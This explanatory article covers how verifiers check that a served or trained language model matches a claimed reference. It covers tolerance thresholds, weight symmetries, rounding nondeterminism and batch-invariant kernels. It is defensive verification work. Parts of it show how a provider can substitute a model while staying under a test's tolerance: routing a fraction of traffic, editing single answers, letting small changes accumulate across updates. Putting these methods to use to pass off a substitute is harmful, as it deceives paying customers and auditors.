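# Tolerance to small model differences: when two models count as the same, and when a tolerant test accepts a substitute

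## What is checked when someone verifies a model

Model verification is the checking of claims about an AI model, such as a company's claim that it sells access to a particular language model, or a developer's claim that it trained a released model in a particular way. The provider runs the model and makes the claim, and the verifier checks it by comparing the provider's output or records with a reference model, meaning a copy or record that the verifier trusts. An exact match is rare even when the provider is honest, because computers round numbers differently and providers serve the same model with different settings. A usable check therefore needs a tolerance, the largest measured difference it will accept. However, a cheaper or weaker model may also differ from the reference by less than the tolerance.

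### How a model produces text

A language model consists of weights, which are a very large collection of numbers, and an architecture, which is the fixed recipe for combining the weights with an input. Software first splits the input text (the prompt) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how training sets the weights. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, measures how much probability it gave to each token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a provider can copy them like any other file.

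Given a prompt, the computer works through the architecture's multiplications and additions and arrives at one score for every token in the vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. A formula named softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the provider or the customer chooses. Jurafsky and Martin work the formula through for the words "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four possible next words:

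| Next word | Score | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly. The serving software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. Instead of drawing at random, it can always take the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

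The random draw can be repeated because computers calculate "random" numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern serving software adds one such random number, scaled by the temperature, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose that at temperature 1 the seed yields −0.3 for "all", +0.4 for "the" and close to zero for the other two. The totals are then 0.9 for "all" and 1.3 for "the", so the output is "the". Anyone who has the same weights, prompt, settings and seed will also get "the", unless two totals are so close that a rounding difference changes which is higher.

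### What quantisation saves

Providers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Quantisation means storing the weights, or doing the arithmetic, with fewer bits, often 8 or 4, by rounding each number to one of a smaller set of values. The rounding slightly shifts the scores the model gives to tokens, which sometimes changes the token it outputs.

The first saving is in memory. Llama-3.1-70B, an openly published Meta model with 70 billion weights, takes 140 GB at 16 bits per weight (*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, 2026), so it needs at least two 80 GB graphics processors. At 4 bits per weight, it takes 35 GB and fits on one.

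The speed gain from 4-bit weights is less certain. Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, collected the public measurements for mid-sized models and found that a 14-billion-weight model ran 2.12 times as fast at 4 bits when it served one request at a time. The processor has to read every weight once for each new token, and smaller weights take less time to read. With 256 requests running together, one reading serves all of them and the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A 12-billion-weight model ran only 2 per cent faster under that load. A busy provider therefore gains less speed from 4-bit weights than a quiet one, but still saves memory.

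Kadvani and colleagues report that 4-bit weights lower scores by 0.43 to 1.43 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam scored out of 100, and by up to about 4 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Few customers would notice such a small loss of quality from the answers alone. Quantisation is an ordinary engineering choice when the provider discloses it, but a compressed copy is a substitute if the provider advertises the full-precision model and serves the compressed one without saying so.

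### Three claims

The most familiar claim is that an API serves the model the customer requested. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends prompts and receives answers. The verifier may be the customer, a researcher or a hired auditor. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes the verifier's usual position as that of an outsider with a fixed user-facing interface and no view of internal records. Some services also return token probabilities with the text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, surveyed providers in March 2025 and found that OpenAI and DeepSeek reported probabilities for the top 20 tokens, Together.ai for a single token, and Anthropic, Mistral and AWS Bedrock for none. If the weights are public, the verifier can run their own copy as a reference. For a closed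 model, the only reference is an official or otherwise trusted service.

The provider can save money by billing for a Llama model with 405 billion weights while running the 70-billion one, or a quantised copy. It can also answer only a fraction of requests with the cheaper model, which saves less but leaves most answers genuine. Cai and colleagues add a more innocent motive: a provider under heavy load may reroute requests to whichever variant has capacity, though the customer still gets something other than what was advertised.

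It is hard to say how common this is, because a mismatch has several possible causes. Gao and colleagues, cited in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and traced 17 of them through 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check based on characteristic response patterns. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google's own API and about 37 per cent through the resellers. A bad score shows that the service behaves differently, but unstable operation could also explain this, so Zhang and colleagues claim evidence of substitution only where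 the responses match some other specific model.

A narrower claim is that a stated model, run with stated settings, produced a particular output from a particular prompt. Karvonen and colleagues specify this claim by fixing the weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. The verifier, which needs its own copy of the weights, feeds in the prompt and the provider's answer and recomputes the scores at every position. It sees the tokens and, if the provider cooperates, some of the activations, which are the intermediate numbers computed between prompt and scores. Activations carry more information per token, but they are evidence only of how the provider computed the scores, so a provider could write any text, run the correct model on it afterwards, and hand over flawless activations.

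Computing the scores is nearly all of the work of serving a model, so that is where a provider saves by cutting corners. The verifier may also be the provider itself, looking for faults that benefit nobody. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being sampled, so some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

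A verifier may also check a developer's claim that a declared training run, on declared data, produced a given set of weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider auditors, regulators and rival states that do not trust each other's accounts of military systems as verifiers. Such a verifier sees the training data, the code, the final weights and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), which is far more than an API customer sees. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, want readers of research papers to be able to check such claims too, including readers who have only the final weights.

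A developer can have several reasons to lie about training. Choi and colleagues consider one who used data that the rules forbid. Liu and Sharma worry about undeclared training on the questions of a test, which inflates the score on it. A developer may also want to save computation. *SciCheck* (2026) cites work showing that an adversary can forge a training log that passes inspection with less computation than an honest run would need. The standard check takes two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with what the developer recorded. Verifiers repeat only a sample of the run. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government that repeated everything would need as much computing power for audits as all developers together use for training. With sampling, however, a lie about only a few data points will almost certainly go undetected.

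### The threshold and its two errors

In each of these checks, the verifier reduces the evidence to a score that measures distance from the reference, then rejects the provider if the score exceeds a threshold and accepts it otherwise. The threshold is the tolerance, expressed on the scale of that score. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it rejects an honest provider, and its power is the probability that it rejects a provider who has substituted the model. Accepting a provider who has substituted the model is called a miss.

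Take 100 honest providers and 100 dishonest ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest scores scatter around 2 and the dishonest ones around 4, each in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, and these are the counts to expect:

| Threshold | Honest providers accused | Dishonest providers caught | Dishonest providers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (strict) | 31 | 93 | 7 |
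| 4 (loose) | 2 | 50 | 50 |

The strict threshold detects 93 per cent of substitutes but wrongly flags almost a third of honest cases. The loose threshold wrongly flags very few honest cases but misses half of the substitutes. No threshold between 2.5 and 4 keeps both kinds of error low. At 3, the midpoint, the test makes about 16 errors of each kind.

More evidence can help. If all the scatter came from random sampling, four times as many requests would halve it, and a threshold of 3 would then accuse about 2 honest providers and miss about 2 dishonest ones. But some honest differences do not average out. Providers choose their own temperatures, default system prompts (standing instructions silently added before the customer's text) and numerical precision, mostly without documenting them. If a system prompt shifts every answer, sending more requests will not remove the shift. *API-TAIL*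 (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) treats the acceptable ways of serving a model as a set of legitimate configurations, any of which counts as honest. A verifier who compares against only one configuration tends to accuse honest providers that use another, but allowing for the whole set makes dishonest providers harder to detect.

That company's own test, which uses only returned text, sent 200 requests per audit to services offering the open model Qwen3.8-27B and asked for short answers. The honest service with the worst record would be falsely accused in 3.5 per cent of audits. The test would catch 33 per cent of simulated providers that passed a tenth of their requests to the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. It would catch practically all of them when the substitute was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from another developer. The threshold was the same in both cases, but the detection rate differed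 because Qwen3.6-27B resembles the claimed model more closely.

A verifier that can recompute the output still has to tolerate some mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues found that an honest provider's tokens agreed with the verifier's recomputation at more than 98 per cent of positions, but not all. Over a few thousand tokens, a rule that allowed no mismatch would accuse practically every honest provider. Yet slightly misconfigured deployments often agreed at more than 95 per cent of positions, so a rule that required only 95 per cent agreement would accept those too.

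## Same weights, same function, same behaviour

A verifier has to decide what the served model and the reference model should have in common before it can decide how much mismatch to accept. There are four possible requirements, each weaker than the one before. Below, $\theta$ stands for a model's weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for the list of scores the model computes for input $x$, and $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the served model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$.

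| Relation | Formula | Evidence that could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter identity | Same architecture, and $\theta_1 = \theta_2$ bit for bit | Equal hashes of the two weight files |
| Functional equality | $f_{\theta_1}(x) = f_{\theta_2}(x)$ for every input $x$ | A mathematical proof, which normally needs both sets of weights |
| Distributional equality | $P_1(y \mid x) = P_2(y \mid x)$ for every prompt $x$ and response $y$ | Functional equality plus identical serving settings; samples can count against it but cannot prove it |
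| Behavioural equivalence | $d(M_1, M_2) \le \tau$ on a stated set of inputs | Measurement on those inputs |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the string, and for modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. Comparing hashes takes little computation, but it fails when the same weights are stored in different layouts. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Two common serving programs store the same GPT-2 weight matrix with rows and columns exchanged. Every number is the same, but the hashes would not match, so the parties have to agree on a file format first. An API customer also cannot compute the hash without the file, and a provider who publishes the right hash may still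 answer requests using another file.

Two models are functionally equal if they compute the same scores, however their weights are stored. Distributional equality is slightly weaker, because different scores can give the same probabilities. Adding 1 to every score in the four-word example from *Speech and Language Processing* leaves all four probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Cai and colleagues use distributional equality to define an honest provider. The distribution behind the API must equal the advertised one for every prompt the user might send.

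To test behavioural equivalence, the verifier must choose the inputs, the measure $d$ and the tolerance $\tau$. The measure might be the share of prompts on which the two models' top-scoring tokens differ, or the gap between their exam scores. Two models can pass under one set of choices and fail under another. If the measure compares randomly sampled text, even two distributionally equal services will show some difference.

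### Different weights, one function

A toy network with one input and two hidden neurons shows why a mismatched hash proves so little. Each neuron multiplies the input by an input weight, applies relu (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone), and multiplies the result by an output weight:

$$f(x) = 2\cdot\mathrm{relu}(x) + 1\cdot\mathrm{relu}(3x)$$

Now swap the two neurons, then double the input weight of the second one and halve its output weight.

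| Version | Input weights | Output weights | f(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | 2·1 + 1·3 = 5 |
| Neurons swapped | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 1·3 + 2·1 = 5 |
| Second neuron rescaled | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 1·3 + 1·2 = 5 |

The three weight files differ, so their hashes differ too. Yet all three versions compute 5·relu(x), for every x and not only for 1.

The swap works in any layer of this kind because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) shows that a hidden layer of $m$ distinct neurons has $m!$ orderings that compute the same function. Ten neurons give 3,628,800 orderings. Layers in a language model have thousands of neurons, and each layer can have its own ordering, so the counts multiply across layers.

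Rescaling works because $\mathrm{relu}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$ for any positive $\alpha$, so in exact arithmetic each neuron has infinitely many equivalent settings. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling fails for other common activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), tanh has a smaller symmetry, in which flipping the signs of both the input and the output weight leaves the function unchanged.

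Current language models are transformers, which alternate layers like the toy one with attention layers, where the model combines information from different positions in the text. Their weights can also be changed without changing their function. Wood and Stringer prove that applying one reordering consistently through all the layers rearranges every weight matrix but leaves the model's function unchanged. In *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) use this to give each recipient of a model a differently arranged copy, so that the developer can trace a leaked file to its recipient. With 16 permitted arrangements for each of two blocks in each of 32 layers, the developer can make about $10^{77}$ distinguishable copies.

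A verifier who holds both weight files can try to undo such a rearrangement, for example by sorting the neurons in each layer by a fixed rule and comparing the results. If no rearrangement or rescaling turns one file into the other, the functions almost certainly differ. For attention, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that the known transformations account for all cases of equal function outside a negligible set of weight settings. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists accidental exceptions that depend on the particular weights. If a relu neuron never switches on, its output weight can take any value, and if two neurons are identical, only the sum of their output weights matters. The toy network is also an accidental case, because both its neurons switch on at zero and a single neuron with input weight 1 and output weight 5 computes the same function.

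All of this holds in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each addition. Reordering the neurons changes the order in which it adds their contributions, which can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small term rounds away. Adding the two small terms first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that two ways of computing one product of the same stored numbers returned 0.1630859375 and 0.162109375. These are neighbouring values in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which many models run.

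The toy network is too small to show the effect. Its sums have only two terms, so swapping them doesn't change a single bit of the result, and doubling and halving are exact in binary. Order can matter in larger sums. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) tried all 720 orders of a six-term BF16 sum inside a language model. Swapping the first two terms never changed the result, but every other change of order did, giving 360 distinct results.

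Wood and Stringer measured how this rounding affects a whole model. They ran Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 500 sentences from Wikipedia, and compared it with reordered copies and with compressed copies in two 8-bit formats, Q8_0 and int8. Their measures included the share of positions at which both models gave the highest score to the same token, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ more.

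| Copy compared with the original | Same top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered (worst of five) | 98.61% | 0.0019 |
| Compressed to Q8_0 | 98.43% | 0.0010 |
| Compressed to int8 | 94.93% | 0.0094 |

Only the reordered copy is functionally equal to the original, but the compressed Q8_0 copy is closer to the original in KL divergence. Any KL tolerance wide enough to accept the reordered copy therefore also accepts the Q8_0 copy. The reordered copy is closer in top-token agreement, but by less than 0.2 percentage points. Wood and Stringer repeated the experiment with a smaller model at 32 and 64 bits, and the gap between the original and the reordered copy shrank to almost nothing, which suggests that rounding caused it.

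Fernandez and colleagues found smaller effects in a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. Reordering alone changed 0.20 per cent of the predicted tokens, and all their transformations together changed 1.77 per cent. The two studies used different models, texts and reorderings, so neither gives a general figure for harmless rearrangement.

### One set of weights, several behaviours

Conversely, a provider can serve a file with the right hash and still get different behaviour from it. The simplest example is temperature, which changes the probabilities but not the weights or the scores.

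A system prompt also changes the scores, because the model receives it as part of the input. Cai and colleagues gave three models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba the system prompt "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" and then asked them who they were. The models identified themselves correctly much less often than before, although their weights had not changed.

Some serving software rounds the weights to 8 bits as it loads them, so the stored file and its hash don't change, but the model runs on different numbers. Whether parameter identity holds then depends on whether the claim is about the stored file or the numbers in use.

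*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the size of such effects with the effect of altering the weights. The researchers studied coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, edit and run code. They ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that its published documentation or common practice allows, and measured in standardised units how far the agent's behaviour moved from that in the default configuration. The median distance was between 4.6 and 13.5 for honest services in three of the nine configurations, and between 1.7 and 3.1 for three derivatives of the weights: the developer's own 4-bit release, a copy with an edit meant to preserve behaviour, and a copy altered so that it no longer refuses requests.

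Lu and colleagues suggest this is probably because prompts and sampling settings shape everything the agent does in a session, while the derivatives change the weights only slightly. A tolerance around the default configuration that is wide enough to accept those honest services also accepts the derivatives. The verifier can avoid this only by comparing the service with each legitimate configuration separately, so the claim has to list those configurations.

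### What a finite test can establish

Functional equality is a claim about every possible input, and a verifier can try only some of them. Suppose two models differ on 1 input in 10,000, and the verifier would notice the difference whenever it hit such an input. The chance that 1,000 random queries all miss is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

The verifier therefore sees perfect agreement about 90 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one difference, it needs about 30,000 queries. A clean run of 1,000 queries supports a weaker conclusion: with 95 per cent confidence, the models differ on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 inputs drawn in the same way. This is a statement of behavioural equivalence that specifies the inputs, measure and tolerance. It gives no assurance about inputs that the verifier's sampling method rarely or never produces.

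Running more queries doesn't help if they all come from a region where the two models agree. With a third neuron, the toy network can compute f(x) + relu(x − 100), which matches the original on every input up to 100 and differs on every input above it. A verifier who tests a million numbers between 0 and 100 will find no difference. Zhao and colleagues describe a general version of this, which they call data-dependent symmetry, where a change to the weights preserves the output on a chosen batch of inputs but not necessarily on others.

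Agreement on some inputs can reveal more about two networks when their structure is known. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions on the weights, two ReLU networks that agree on a suitable set of inputs must have the same weights up to reordering and rescaling. However, an API customer cannot check these conditions, because they apply to both networks and the customer cannot inspect the provider's weights.

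A verifier with both sets of weights could try to prove equality without testing, but this is hard in general. An input on which the models differ is quick to check but can be hard to find. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving the outputs of two relu networks stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other on every input in a region is coNP-complete. In the worst case, the running time of every known method rises very steeply with the size of the networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) shows the same for the more modest aim of proving that two networks always rank the same answer first.

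Zhan and colleagues address the easier question of whether two programs built to run the same model compute the same function. Their tool, EMERGE, breaks both programs into graphs of elementary operations and runs them on the same input. Where two intermediate results agree to within 0.01, it treats the match as a hint and looks for a rule that would make the two operations equal in general. A logic solver checks the rule if the operations are simple enough. Otherwise the tool uses randomised tests, chiefly for fused routines that it cannot analyse internally. If the rules connect the two programs all the way to their final outputs, the tool declares them equivalent.

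EMERGE found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones that developers later confirmed, so it is useful for more than verification. But because some of its rules rest on random trials, its verdict is strong evidence, not a complete proof. It also requires access to the code. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) offers a test that requires only queries and comes with formal guarantees, but the guarantees cover only a restricted type of transformer.

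### Small steps add up

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. The first three relations are transitive, but behavioural equivalence is not, even though an equivalence relation in mathematics must be.

Suppose a verifier asks each new version of a model the same 1,000 questions, and accepts the version if at most 20 answers differ from those of the last accepted one. The provider releases ten updates, each of which changes the answers to 15 questions that no earlier update affected. Every update passes, yet the tenth version differs from the original on 150 questions, more than seven times the tolerance. In general, for any measure that behaves like an ordinary distance, if each version is within $\tau$ of the previous one, the version after $n$ updates can be as far as $n\tau$ from the original.

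Some popular measures do not even give that guarantee. The KL divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

A model might answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question half of the time. One update could lower this to 10 per cent, and the next to 1 per cent. The divergence would be 0.51 for the first update and 0.14 for the second, but 1.61 between the original and final versions, which is more than twice the sum of the two steps.

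A verifier can stop the drift by comparing every version with the original reference. Legitimate improvements will then also fail eventually, and someone has to decide whether the newer model can be sold under the same name. Even with a fixed reference, two approved providers can be within $\tau$ of it on opposite sides, so a customer who switches between them may see a change of up to $2\tau$.

### Five hard cases

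The relations come apart in cases that a verifier could plausibly meet. In the table, "M" is the claimed model.

| What the provider serves | Parameter identity with M | Functional equality | Distributional equality | Behavioural equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of M with permuted neurons | No | Yes, in exact arithmetic | Yes, in exact arithmetic and with the same settings | Yes, if the tolerance covers rounding |
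| The developer's official 8-bit release | No | No | No | Depends on the format and the tolerance |
| A copy edited to change one answer | No | No | No | Yes, unless the test includes that question |
| A retrained twin | No | No | No | Only with a loose tolerance |
| A router that sometimes calls another model | Only on some requests | Only on some requests | No | Yes, if it diverts few enough requests |

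The permuted copy counts as M for anyone who cares only about the answers, but not for a developer who uses the arrangement of the weights to trace leaks. "This is model M" is true if it means that the copy computes M's function, and false if it means that the copy is M's file. A contract that defines the model by its hash excludes the permuted copy, probably unintentionally.

**The official 8-bit release** fails all three exact relations, because rounding the weights changes the function. Most customers would still accept it as M if the developer published it under M's name. Lu and colleagues handle this by defining a claim as a model together with a finite list of configurations in which the provider may serve it. Each configuration fixes the sampling settings, the reasoning mode, any system prompt or context that the provider adds, and the number format. For Qwen3.5-27B, they put the developer's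 8-bit release on the list and treated the same developer's 4-bit release as a substitute. The boundary between 8 and 4 bits comes from this list, not from any formula in the first table, so a customer who sees only the name "Qwen3.5-27B" cannot know where the boundary is.

**The edited copy** can pass any test that limits only the average difference in behaviour. If the provider alters one answer, such as the recommended dose of a drug, the average difference over 1,000 other questions can be practically zero. Limiting the largest difference instead helps only if the test includes the altered question. The claim "This is M" therefore rules out this copy only if it refers to the weights or the function. A hash check would reject the edited copy, but also the harmless permuted one, and an ordinary behavioural test accepts both. To tell them apart, the verifier needs both files and has to undo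 the permutation before comparing them.

**The retrained twin** comes from running M's training recipe again from a different random start. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) notes that such networks lie far apart in their weights but express similar functions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen and Marconato, 2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models' output distributions does not guarantee similar internal representations, so a twin could pass a comparison of answers but fail a comparison of activations. The twin satisfies the claim "this model came from M's recipe", which may be all that a regulator of training data wants to know, but not the claim "this is the model whose safety tests the developer published", because the developer ran those tests on different weights.

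**The router** has no single set of weights to compare. Cai and colleagues describe its output as a mixture. If it diverts a fraction $r$ of requests at random to a substitute S, then

$$P_{\text{served}}(y \mid x) = (1-r)\,P_M(y \mid x) + r\,P_S(y \mid x)$$

If a provider diverts a fraction $r$ of its traffic from M to S, the resulting distribution of responses differs from M's by $r$ times the difference between S and M. Total variation distance measures this difference as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all responses. If S is 0.3 from M on the tested prompts and the tolerance is 0.05, the provider can divert up to a sixth of its traffic and stay within the tolerance.

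Lu and colleagues define an honest provider as one that serves M in a single listed configuration throughout an audit, so diverting even one request makes the provider's claim false. Read literally, this also excludes a provider that splits requests between two listed configurations, which seems stricter than most customers would want. A provider that routes openly could instead claim that at least 95 per cent of requests go to M. That claim can be true, but it does not describe what a customer who pays for M on every request has bought.

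## Why the same weights give different outputs

Rounding gave the reordered copies of a model slightly different scores from the original. Such differences, called numerical noise, can also arise when two computers run the same unaltered model on the same prompt but do the arithmetic in a different order or at a different precision.

### How the order of addition changes a score

The 16-bit format BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078) between 1 and 2, so the computer rounds every result in that range to the nearest multiple. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1, which is exactly 1.0043.

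| Order | First addition | Second addition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small numbers first | 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043 | 1.0043 is just past the midpoint (1.0039), so it rounds up | 1.0078 |
| Large number second | 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds to 1 | 1.0027 rounds down | 1 |

In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders of addition give the same total, because the values it can represent lie much closer together. But Yuan and colleagues also give an FP32 sum whose last bits depend on the order.

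A model's scores depend on a huge number of such sums, many with thousands of terms. A small program called a kernel determines how a graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among its cores. Which kernel runs often depends on the batch, the set of requests that the provider processes together.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) uses a matrix multiplication that produces 1,024 × 1,024 results to explain how batch size can affect rounding. If each core computes a block of 128 × 128 results by itself, only 64 of the 132 cores on Nvidia's H100 have work. A faster kernel splits each sum in two, gives the halves to different cores and then adds the two partial results. For a sum of four terms, this would turn ((a + b) + c) + d into (a + b) + (c + d). A larger batch has enough blocks to keep every core busy without splitting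 the sums, so the number of other customers' requests can change the rounding in yours.

The grouping also depends on how the software reaches a given position in the text. The software normally reads the prompt in one pass and then writes the answer one token at a time. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Detent* that reading 100 tokens and then writing 50 groups the terms differently from reading all 150 at once. When a verifier feeds in a finished answer, the software reads the prompt and answer together, so the scores may differ even on the provider's own machine.

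The GPU model matters because the chip fixes part of the order of addition. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that each multiplication unit in Nvidia's A100 adds eight products at a time to a running total, and that other GPU generations group the products differently. The number of GPUs can also matter when a large model is split across several. In tensor parallelism, each GPU adds up its share of the terms in a layer, and the GPUs then combine their partial sums. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that outputs differed between one, two, four and eight GPUs. Placing whole layers on different GPUs doesn't have this effect, because each sum is then computed on a single GPU.

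LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by the developers of the serving program SGLang, calls varying batch size the largest source of differences in output. Cankaya ranks batch size among the smallest effects, behind number format, the software for attention layers and GPU model. The two claims are compatible because batch size is often the only one of these factors that changes between requests within one installation, while two providers may differ in all of them.

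### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most rounding differences leave the highest-scoring token in place, but they can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues report a run in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent. Greedy decoding therefore selected a different word in each run, and that word became part of the input for everything that followed.

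Such near-ties are common in long answers. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in 12 set-ups that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Across the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, greedy answers diverged at some point on over 90 per cent of problems in BF16 and 2.2 per cent in FP32.

Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of variation. Their layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If two experts are almost tied for selection, a rounding difference can send the token to a different one. Because each expert performs a different calculation, this turns a tiny difference into a larger one before the model produces its scores.

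Some of these models also limit how many tokens an expert can take from one batch. When an expert is full, where a token goes can depend on which other tokens are sent to the same expert. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the result can then depend on what other customers wrote. This would happen even in exact arithmetic, so it isn't a rounding effect. It may be uncommon in practice. Cankaya varied the neighbouring requests in two widely used serving programs and found that their number could change an output, but their contents never did. Xin and colleagues assume that each request's exact result depends only on its own input, so their method does not cover a model with such limits.

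### A thousand runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, and generated 1,000 tokens each time with greedy decoding. With exact arithmetic, all the answers would have been the same, but the lab got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

The first 102 tokens were identical in every run. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". The answers kept diverging after that, so two picked at random from the thousand would match in full less than 8 per cent of the time. A verifier who reran the prompt once and required identical text would reject this honest service more than nine times in ten. Checking each token given the provider's own preceding text avoids most of this problem, because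 an early split then counts as one mismatch instead of hundreds.

The customer sees different outputs because the load on the server changes the batch size, which changes the order of addition. The lab concluded that the server is deterministic, in that the same set of simultaneous requests always gives the same outputs. A common explanation for the variation is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and the machine adds their results as they arrive, but running a language model normally involves no such additions. When the lab repeated one BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit.

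To remove the effect, the lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. For matrix multiplication, it used one kernel configuration for every batch. For attention, it split each sum into pieces of a fixed size rather than into a fixed number of pieces. For example, a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

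The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds. The lab had put little effort into making its kernels fast, so the necessary slowdown is probably smaller.

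### The argument for tolerating noise

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, a system for checking computations on other people's hardware, make the case for accepting small numerical differences. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. Honest reruns of the same model give different outputs.
2. The differences seldom matter to the user.
3. Removing them costs speed or the freedom to choose hardware.
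4. A test should therefore accept them.

Honest reruns differ on an ordinary service, but a verifier who knows the conditions of the original run can avoid this. Cankaya ran unmodified serving software and got bit-identical results after fixing the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and its kernel, the tensor-parallel split and the batch size. Different physical cards of the same model gave the same results. The exception was a kernel for some integer-quantised models that adds results in the order they arrive, and switching to another kernel fixed the problem.

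Only the batch size changes while the service is running, so the provider would have to record one extra number for each pass through the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, so the verifier may not need the same hardware. An auditor with a cooperative provider can therefore use rounding as evidence of which set-up the provider used, but an API customer cannot, because providers don't normally report these details.

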